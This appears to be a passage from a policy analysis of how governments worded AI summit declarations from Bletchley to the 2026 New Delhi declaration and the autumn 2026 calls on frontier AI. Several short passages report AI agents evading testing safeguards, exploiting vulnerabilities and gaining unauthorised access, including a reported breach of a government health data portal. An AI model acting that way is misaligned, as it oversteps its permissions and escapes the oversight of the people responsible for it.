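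Britain has tended to want statements that describe the danger clearly but leave open whether to legislate. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak asked how anyone could write laws that make sense for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed testing the models first, so he could press for the word "catastrophic" without planning a law. Labour, which took office in July 2024, promised legislation on the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the time of the Paris summit. Its ministers speak of "opportunity" and "security", and object to general passages on governance that don't make clear what anyone will do. On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

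China asks for equality between states. Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, said at Bletchley that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published two weeks earlier, the Chinese government called for human control of AI, respect for sovereignty and a greater voice for developing countries. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct AI development in other countries. China has a practical reason to object, since the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to it.

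China already regulates generative AI closely, so a warning about risk does not threaten its domestic policy. It has more reason to resist a text that lets a few Western governments set the standards or that could justify further export controls. In New Delhi, another Chinese vice-minister, Chen Jiachang, again emphasised cooperation on global governance and the benefits of open-source AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

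India wants wording that helps it obtain and build AI. It has no AI statute, and its government's November 2025 guidelines include the principle "innovation over restraint". *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) describes an effort to refocus global AI governance on access and the inclusion of poorer countries. India argues that a country without chips, models or trained staff gets none of the benefits of AI and has little influence over its safety.

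India's officials favour the words "access", "democratising" and "voluntary", and would resist duties that only rich countries could afford. In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, Lele and Pradhan (2026) similarly argued for voluntary mechanisms with some accountability, and for outcomes that India could implement at home. They work at a defence think tank and do not speak for the government.

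Many other developing countries also put access and capacity first. Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, told an AI summit in Kigali in April 2025 that Africa must not be left behind and have to catch up once again. A health ministry with no computing power gains little from a promise that next year's models will be safe. Its officials may suspect that safety rules will give companies another reason to refuse them access, and Brookings mentions this fear of exclusion through regulatory barriers. These governments ask for "capacity-building" and "bridging digital divides", and they distrust warnings that come without an offer of help. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda still acknowledged the danger, accepting the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley and "severe" in Seoul.

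### Paris, February 2025: two refusals for different reasons

France broadened the summit's agenda before governments negotiated the statement's wording. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics, none of them specifically about severe risk: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence.

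In the draft of 30 January that Transformer published, "sustainable" appears six times, "inclusive" five times and "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The drafters did not mention frontier AI, misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons or the thresholds planned in Seoul. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, so governments could claim continuity without repeating any of the earlier warnings.

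Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought signing it would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if the United States didn't sign, Britain should consider not signing either.

If any EU government asked to restore the warnings, it did not succeed. The text the Council of the EU sent to delegations on 7 February differs from the leaked draft in one sentence about governance, and has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI. The only reservation the Council recorded when the member states approved the text came from Italy, which wanted more details of a proposed platform for public-interest AI before deciding whether to join it.

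The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* mentions reports that American officials were concerned about the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". RUSI treats it as speculation that the United States objected to language on diversity and inclusivity, but the explanation is plausible. Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office, and the summit statement had "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title.

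None of that has much to do with regulating frontier AI, but other parts of the statement do. The signatories promised to "promote coordination in international governance" and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue. An administration that rejects global governance of AI is very unlikely to have welcomed either.

The British complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently did not object to the word "sustainable". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the AI minister, Feryal Clark, telling Parliament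 in March that Britain had worked hard for text that balanced opportunity with security.

The government's explanation did not convince everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words ministers had wanted removed. Lord Vallance, answering for the government, offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote to another peer and repeated the spokesperson's February explanation almost word for word.

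MLex reported speculation that Britain had mainly wanted to side with Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied a connection. Britain's stated reason is at least consistent with the text, which contains nothing on national security. The text could have addressed it despite the footnote on civil uses, because terrorists can misuse a civilian model.

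On this evidence, France could have partly satisfied the United States by dropping the word "inclusive" and Britain by adding a paragraph on security, and neither change would necessarily have upset the other government. Governance was harder to resolve, because Britain wanted to know how it would work and the United States didn't want it.

### New Delhi, February 2026: agreement without the word "risk"

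India obtained the American endorsement that France had failed to get. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists as endorsers 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported 86 countries at publication. Adding the two organisations probably explains the initial total of 88.

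The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, but "risk", "harm", "safety", "frontier" and "governance" never occur. The closest it comes to a warning is the clause "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The rest of that sentence deals with "security in AI systems", company measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks, so a reader could take the whole passage to be about protecting AI from hackers. Free Malaysia Today described the declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the governments named none of these.

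A comparison with the Paris statement shows how much of the vocabulary had changed in a year.

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Desired qualities of AI | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Sharing the benefits | "inclusive", "bridge digital divides" | "democratizing AI resources" |
| Environment | "sustainable for people and the planet" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
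| International rules | "coordination in international governance" | "international cooperation", "respecting national sovereignty" |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Named | Not named |
| Human rights and gender equality | Named | Not named |
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Praised | Not named |
| Danger | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | "the potential security aspects" |

India changed even its own terms. Its programme for the summit included working groups on "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the corresponding headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Both changes removed words that the Trump administration disliked or was reported to dislike. They are the best evidence that India adjusted the text for Washington, though they don't prove that an American official asked for them.

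The changes were finished before the summit opened. The revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February is almost identical to the final declaration, except that it lacks the list of countries and a few small corrections. Publication was delayed by a day because India wanted more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters on 20 February, according to The Straits Times. He had more than 70 signatories and hoped for over 80. He declined to give details of the text, and TIME noted that little about it was public beyond one line in a European Union press release.

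The omissions came despite warnings. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, which, Brookings says, discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to IAPS, Sam Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and suggested a body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Governments could describe the declaration in opposite ways because little of it was specific. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The same day, Kratsios rejected global AI governance altogether in New Delhi. Neither misrepresented the declaration, which does not address global governance.

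The United States put its own preferences into a separate declaration with India, also dated 20 February. In it, the two governments promised a global approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", a phrase the EU might have found hard to accept in the main text.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, told the news agency AFP that the American endorsement was proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the most important thing was that governments had made any commitments at all, and he wanted them to build on these with binding ones. But the declaration does not describe catastrophic harm, so future negotiators who want agreed language on severe risk will have to go back to the texts agreed at Bletchley or Seoul.

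### Testing the explanation

Several governments have changed their positions without changing their rules, so laws and regulatory traditions alone do not decide what governments accept.

| Government | How its position moved | Law on frontier AI | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joined the Seoul texts in 2024, refused Paris in 2025 | No federal statute, but Trump revoked Biden's order | Changed |
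| United States | Refused Paris, endorsed New Delhi | No federal statute | Same |
| United Kingdom | Led Bletchley in 2023, refused Paris | None | Changed |
| United Kingdom | Refused Paris, endorsed New Delhi | None | Same |
| India | Accepted "catastrophic" in 2023, hosted a text without "risk" in 2026 | None | Same |
| France | Hosted a text with little on risk in 2025, led a safety call in November 2026 | EU AI Act | Same |

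The change of government best explains the first row. The companies, the technology and the competition with China were much the same in February 2025 as in May 2024, but the new president had a different view of regulation. The second row also supports regulation as the explanation, because the administration stayed the same while the text changed to suit it. India offered voluntary measures and no global governance, and the United States accepted. Brookings infers that the Trump administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding international rules.

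Britain's choices are harder to explain. It refused the Paris statement for being vague about governance and weak on national security, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which omits governance and has one ambiguous sentence on security. Ministers could argue that the declaration isn't vague about governance because it doesn't address it. But the speculation about Washington looks stronger after New Delhi. Britain and the United States have taken the same side, for or against, on all ten of the main texts published between November 2023 and November 2026. Two allies with similar interests might do this without coordinating, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

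India and France show how much a government's choice of words depends on what it wants from its own summit. Narendra Modi's officials accepted "catastrophic" in 2023, when they were guests and the host had chosen safety as the subject. They left out "risk" in 2026, when they were hosting and wanted a large meeting about development. France also changed its approach under the same president, going from Bouverot's "science fiction" remark to an initiative on AI safety. The summer's attacks by AI agents may have changed French officials' minds.

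The EU also endorsed every summit text from Bletchley to New Delhi while it wrote and then began to apply the AI Act. In New Delhi it accepted "industry-led voluntary measures", perhaps because the same sentence includes "appropriate policy frameworks". Most governments are similarly flexible. Of the 28 countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey are on the New Delhi list. A government's regulatory approach seems to predict which words it will ask to change, but it is a poor guide to whether the government will refuse a text that omits the words it prefers.

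Industrial interest explains the hosts' choice of words fairly well. The Straits Times reported that India expected more than $200 billion in AI investment over two years, and IAPS observes that India was continuing a practice from Paris of using the summit to attract money. A government courting AI companies has a reason not to dwell on the catastrophes they might cause. The United States also had a commercial interest in signing. Kratsios promoted American chips and models to countries that want control over their own AI, and refusing their declaration would have hurt that effort.

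The same interest does not explain Bletchley, where Sunak put catastrophic harm at the centre of his text even though he also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. Labour's enthusiasm for growth also gave it no reason to refuse the Paris statement. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes Labour's plan to make Britain an "AI Superpower" by 2030, and a statement with so little about risk would not have hindered that plan. Some of the companies have also asked for more oversight than governments were prepared to offer, as Altman did in New Delhi.

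Rivalry between the United States and China is the weakest explanation for the choice of words. Both countries accepted the G20's principles and the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but they took different positions at the two summits in between. In Seoul in 2024, the United States accepted the ministerial statement, while China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Rivalry may have contributed, but China had accepted the stronger word "catastrophic" alongside the United States at Bletchley six months earlier. In Paris, China signed and the United States did not. Vance warned other countries there that cheap technology could mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. But the reported American objections to the Paris statement concerned words that China had not introduced and had no particular stake in.

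The United States and China seem to pursue their rivalry in other documents. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, at the time of its February summit, according to Fortune. In November it signed the group's San Francisco Declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) placed in the context of competition with China. In February, India could therefore agree with China on how to describe AI while also agreeing with the United States on who should supply it. Rivalry would matter more if a summit text called on governments to restrain their developers, because each power would then have to worry that the other would sign without restraining its own.

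## Wording a disagreement so that all sides can sign

When governments disagree about a sentence but all want to keep its topic in the text, drafters look for words that each government can accept for its own reasons. The negotiators at Bletchley mostly did this with qualifying phrases and careful ordering. In the autumn of 2026, American diplomats and their counterparts added two more unusual devices, a footnote explaining a single term and two names for the same set of talks.

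### Qualifiers

A qualifier lets each government decide how far a sentence applies to it. The Bletchley text published by the UK government contains "as appropriate" three times, "where appropriate" twice, "national circumstances" twice and "pro-innovation and proportionate" once.

The position of a qualifier can change what governments have promised. In the declaration, they resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". "As appropriate" applies only to "act", so they promised to study the risks in any case and to act on them if they saw fit. Without the qualifier, a government that identified a danger and then did nothing would have broken its promise. As written, the declaration lets that government reply that action was not appropriate, and it gives nobody else the job of judging whether that is true.

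The sentence on national policy is the most heavily qualified.

| As agreed | Without the qualifier | What the qualifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| "building respective risk-based policies across our countries" | Building risk-based policies across our countries | Each country writes its own policy, and the policies need not match |
| "collaborating as appropriate" | Collaborating | A government can keep its test results to itself |
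| "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" | No such clause | One country can pass a law while another relies on voluntary promises |

Without the qualifiers, this would be a joint project to keep people safe from frontier AI, but they let a government comply by carrying on with its existing plans and occasionally talking to the others. The underlying disagreement was about law, since the EU, the United States and Britain each had a different approach and none could have accepted another's as the common one.

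Some of these qualifiers partly reflect legal limits on what a signatory can promise. The European Commission cannot promise action in areas that the EU treaties leave to the member states, and a federal government may need the consent of its provinces. But a reader can't tell from "applicable legal frameworks" whether a government faces a real legal obstacle or just doesn't want to act.

"Pro-innovation and proportionate" covers the same disagreement by joining two adjectives. A government that dislikes regulation can quote the first, and one with strict rules can quote the second, because strict rules are proportionate to a grave danger. The governments recognised only that countries "should consider the importance of" such an approach, without promising to follow it or even to consider it. The drawback is that the sentence looks like guidance but rules out no policy.

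Another phrase, "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", occurs four times. Governments that want no new institutions can point to the word "existing", and those that want a new one can call it a "relevant initiative", but the phrase doesn't require any organisation to do the work.

Countries also used qualified wording on the second day of the summit, when a smaller group discussed safety testing. A week later, ministers reported in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that participating countries had committed to state-led evaluation and safety research "depending on their circumstances".

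### Balance and order

The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and turns to risks only in the third paragraph, starting with those in daily life, such as bias and loss of privacy. Frontier AI comes up in the fourth paragraph, with the word "catastrophic" near its end.

This order covered a disagreement about priorities. According to UK Parliament, participants expressed "a range of views" about which risks should come first, and agreed that work on frontier AI did not exclude work on existing harms. The declaration therefore doesn't help officials who have money for only one programme decide which to fund.

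The text addresses development alongside safety. One paragraph opens with everyone's role in making AI safe and ends with the "development gap" between rich and poor countries. A government that suspects that safety rules hold back its economy can therefore sign a safety text that also acknowledges its need for growth.

The two subjects get equal space in that paragraph, but the wording on developing countries is weaker. Governments wrote "we resolve" four times in the declaration, each time about cooperation, research or dialogue. They only "welcome" policies that "could help" developing countries build AI capacity. In a separate announcement, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others put up £80 million for AI work with African institutions. So there was funding to support the wording on development, but African governments could not cite the declaration to claim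 a share of it.

### The asterisk in Atlanta

Footnotes in these texts are usually about small matters. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, ends with a note that "countries" includes international organisations, which allowed the EU to be listed. But the footnote that Australia, India, Japan and the United States agreed on 31 October 2026 was about what to call the whole subject.

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he was renaming artificial intelligence. On 29 September he signed an executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

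Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake and compared it to "fake news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. Hindustan Times linked the new name to public hostility to AI, citing a poll in which 71% of Americans wanted stricter guardrails.

Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system whose abilities far exceed those of any human. The executive order instead defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which Business Today summarises as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That definition covers software people already have on their phones, such as spam filters. Sam Altman was using the researchers' meaning when he predicted superintelligence in New Delhi.

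Both meanings appear in a single VOA report from November. In it, "SI" stands for the software that armies use now, while Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns about superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people. The report also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", presumably in Wang's sense.

In a statement on catastrophic harm, a government promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control could cover today's chatbots or only machines that nobody has built, depending on how the term is read. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out both "AI" and "SI" and describing the systems' capabilities instead, as Bletchley's definition of frontier AI does.

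The ministers in Atlanta kept the American term all six times and, as the Los Angeles Times reported, used the footnote to translate it as "artificial intelligence" for the other three countries. India and Japan had their own usage to protect because their prime ministers had issued a joint statement in July on cooperation in "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

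The footnote currently records no difference in meaning, because under the US executive order the term also refers to artificial intelligence. But the order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, which might "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the old one. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the term's American meaning would narrow, while under the footnote the other three governments would keep the meaning they had accepted.

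A footnote lets everyone see the disagreement, but it is awkward to copy from one document to the next. The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (the Quad is this four-country group) reported that part of a promised $85 million in assistance would go through a "Quad SI Accelerator". Indian Defense News' *Quad Launches $85 Million Trusted AI Push* (2026) printed the same passage in quotation marks, but with "Quad AI Accelerator" and "artificial intelligence", and no asterisk. Either an official version with those words exists or the outlet changed the wording.

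The order may create a bigger problem for negotiators who rely on agreed language. It does not affect earlier documents, but every useful sentence from Bletchley and Seoul contains the term "AI", so American officials who want to reuse one in a new statement will probably have to replace the term or ask for another asterisk.

### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China did not use a footnote. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on talks in May 2026, when Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on AI governance. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet that also reported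 Xi's agreement to use the term.

In a statement the next day, Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that China said it valued Washington's use of the American term, wording that did not commit China to using the term itself.

Chinese state media have continued to use "AI" rather than "SI". Before the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used the term in describing the preparatory talks. In November, two months after the supposed agreement on "SI", Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi as speaking of "artificial intelligence (AI)".

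The two governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. The American phrases in the table come from the fact sheet and from a speech by US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, which the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese phrases come from the accounts above and from The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

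| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits" and prevent misunderstandings | To improve AI governance; an "important pathway" for advancing AI |
| Human control | "keeping human judgment firmly in command" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Practical work | A channel for incidents, and exchanges on how to test models | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

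The two governments' accounts of the dialogue are closest on human control, which suggests some common ground despite the different labels. They are furthest apart on "governance". American officials have rejected global governance outright, and Washington's description of the dialogue doesn't use the word.

Since September the dialogue has produced little that outsiders can check. The White House promised another exchange by November and a separate channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. It gave no starting date for the channel (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026) and did not explain which incidents would count. In his speech, reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

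Bessent also said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* in Mint. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions dates from that meeting, but neither government has put the understanding in writing. On trade, China's commerce ministry announced that a new joint Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported in The Straits Times. No comparable announcement of a formal session on AI has come to light. The officials may have met quietly, but they have published no joint text.

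### The argument over deliberate ambiguity

Diplomats call wording of this sort "constructive ambiguity", a phrase often credited to Henry Kissinger. Its defenders argue that the alternative is usually no text at all. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, made a similar point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggesting that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If the two governments had insisted on one name for the dialogue, or on an exact list of incidents, they might not have agreed to a dialogue at all.

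Defenders also argue that a vague text gives later negotiators a place to start. The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" before "territories". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, and Arab governments took it to mean all of them. Egypt and Israel based their 1979 peace treaty on the resolution.

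Critics of ambiguous wording can cite the same resolution, because diplomats still argue about which territories it meant more than half a century later. They object that the dispute comes back when somebody has to act on the text, and by then each side may feel cheated.

In Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, for example, the parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists believed that Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), could not stay in government unless the IRA disarmed. Sinn Féin answered that it had promised only to use its influence. The British government suspended the new power-sharing administration over the issue in February 2000, and the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. Yet the agreement survived, and a more exact text might not have won enough support in 1998.

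In May 2026 the United States and China both endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine.

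The phrase's history supports both sides of the argument. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, according to InfoCom, the agreed basis also included respect. Chinese leaders have long asked for mutual respect, so they probably used the vague phrase to get a word they wanted. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, Global Times reported. The phrase did not settle whether a stable relationship allows new export controls.

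### Telling useful ambiguity from a hidden dispute

The best way to test whether a difference in wording matters is to apply both terms to a particular case and ask whether the governments would act differently. As long as the executive order's present definition stands, American and Chinese officials would identify the same systems and warn each other about the same accidents, whether they call it an "SI" dialogue or an "AI" dialogue.

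The word "incident" is less straightforward. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent breached a Chinese portal in the same way and nobody came to harm, Washington would have to call Beijing on Triolo's reading, but probably not on Chan's. These are analysts' expectations, not government positions, but the published wording fits both.

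A deliberate attack would be even harder. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from attacks people carry out with AI. Neither government is likely to use the channel to report an operation by its own hackers, and nothing they have published explains whether one government could demand an answer from the other about such an operation.

Imagining the opposite of a phrase also helps show whether it hides a disagreement. No government would sign a call for anti-innovation and disproportionate regulation, so the Bletchley phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate" hides very little disagreement and resolves none. The qualifier in "as appropriate act" does hide a dispute, because the opposite is a promise to act whenever governments identify a danger, which some campaigners would welcome and most of the governments at Bletchley would have refused. That dispute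 has not come into the open because the declaration does not say when anyone must act. The Northern Irish text had a two-year limit, which forced the parties to find out what they had agreed.

Appointing people to settle the meaning later is also a good sign. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require companies at home to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. If they appoint such staff and publish a threshold, September's vague wording will look like a sensible start. A deadline alone is weaker evidence, since the Seoul ministers set one for their risk thresholds and missed it.

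Comparing successive texts can also help show whether an ambiguity is useful, because useful ambiguity tends to shrink as officials work on it. Bessent mentioned testing models before release, which is more specific than "risks and benefits", but so far only the American side has described the work in that detail.

When a disagreement over wording reflects a real dispute, drafters can also state each side's position in the text. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China each set out their own views on Asia in separate, attributed passages, then listed the points they shared. The two governments could do the same for AI incidents. Each would list the events it was willing to report, and the agreement would cover the events on both lists.

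## Attaching commitments to the description of risk

Governments can agree that frontier AI is dangerous without agreeing that any of them should act. To turn a sentence such as "frontier models pose serious risks" into a commitment, drafters have to add who will act, what they will do, by when, and who will check. Each addition gives some delegation a new reason to object, so in many texts drafters only name an actor and choose a mild verb.

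### Verbs from weak to strong

Diplomats pay close attention to the main verb of each sentence because it shows how much a government has promised. The table ranks the common verbs. Some of its examples come from the two open calls of autumn 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

| Verb | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Note | Mentions something without approving it | At the Paris summit of February 2025, governments noted the voluntary commitments launched at earlier summits |
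| Recognise | Accepts that something is true or necessary | In the Paris Call, governments recognise the need for clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage |
| Encourage | Asks others to act without insisting | In July 2024 the UN General Assembly encouraged governments to help developing countries with AI training |
| Call for | Makes a public demand | The Call for Control calls for companies to develop safety protocols |
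| Explore | Takes on the study of an idea, but not the idea | The Call for Control wants UN members to explore creating an international institution |
| Agree to | Accepts a task | Signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish some of their test results |
| Commit to | Promises an action or a result | In the Paris Call, developers commit to build mechanisms for shutting models down |

The order of these verbs is a convention, and drafters could reasonably disagree about the middle of it. Signatories can use "call for" to demand a great deal, but usually from somebody else, while a commitment to "explore" something requires little but can apply to the signatory itself.

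Suppose governments want a sentence on reporting AI accidents. They could write any of these:

- Governments note that some developers report serious incidents.
- Governments encourage developers to report serious incidents.
- Governments will explore a shared system for reporting serious incidents.
- Governments commit to send one another every report of a serious incident within 72 hours.

The first two of these commitments are impossible to break, and a single meeting of officials would satisfy the third. The last is the only one that outsiders could easily catch a government breaking.

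A second verb can also weaken a strong one. In November 2026 the British and Norwegian ministers for AI "committed to explore collaboration" on model testing, computing and defence, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The word "explore" limits the commitment to looking into working together.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

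The Call that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is only about 240 words long, excluding signatures. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders state that the rapid development of frontier models poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". "Serious" is weaker than Bletchley's "catastrophic" and Seoul's "severe", and the leaders do not name any specific field of risk, such as biotechnology.

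They relied instead on recent events, writing that AI systems had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They didn't name a company, but the July breach of Hugging Face fits the description. A sceptical government can dismiss a forecast as speculation, but it would find it much harder to dismiss something that has already happened. But none of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe, so a text that relies on them can't easily use a stronger adjective.

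The leaders then made three demands. They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. "Mandatory" is an odd word here because only governments can make testing compulsory, and none of the signatories promised a law. Taken literally, the demand is for each company to impose a testing rule on itself.

The Call also asks companies to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks", but does not specify who decides what is sufficient. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns less than one who can also switch off its safeguards, as AISI did in its cyber tests.

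The next demand is for governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The last part addresses developing countries' worries about access, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa both signed.

Finally, the leaders want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This is the most ambitious idea in the Call, but "explore" is the Call's weakest operative verb. UN members could meet the demand by discussing the idea and rejecting it. The institution would also only "enable" verification, so someone else might have to do the checking.

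The leaders called for action without committing to any, so a signatory that did nothing after September would not have broken a promise. But they addressed their own governments as well as others, so a member of parliament in Ottawa or Berlin can fairly ask what the government has done about common standards.

### Who joined the Call and who stayed away

The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan and four of the five Nordic countries. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among the first signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all headquartered outside the 20 countries.

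France's absence stood out because so many of its European partners had signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published two days after the launch, reported that the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. It also listed India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries that had not signed, and cautioned that a missing signature should not be read as opposition to the Call's principle.

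Reports differ on whether France has joined since then. The Finnish president's list dates from the day of the launch, so it cannot settle the matter. Indirect evidence suggests that France at least approves of the Call, though this does not show that it has signed. The Paris Call, which Emmanuel Macron signed seven weeks after the launch, includes the earlier Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation".

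There is no known public explanation from the United States, China or Britain. Washington had asked the G20 not to create new oversight bodies for AI, and the Call proposes considering one, but the US government has not given this as its reason.

Britain has since proposed an agreement of its own. At the beginning of December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

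- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn his guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. The guardrails overlap so much with the Call that Britain is unlikely to have been absent because it disagreed with the Call's aims. But they still only describe a good outcome. Before the G20 could adopt them as commitments, its sherpas would have to decide, for example, who appoints the independent experts and what happens if a company turns them away.

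### The Paris Call

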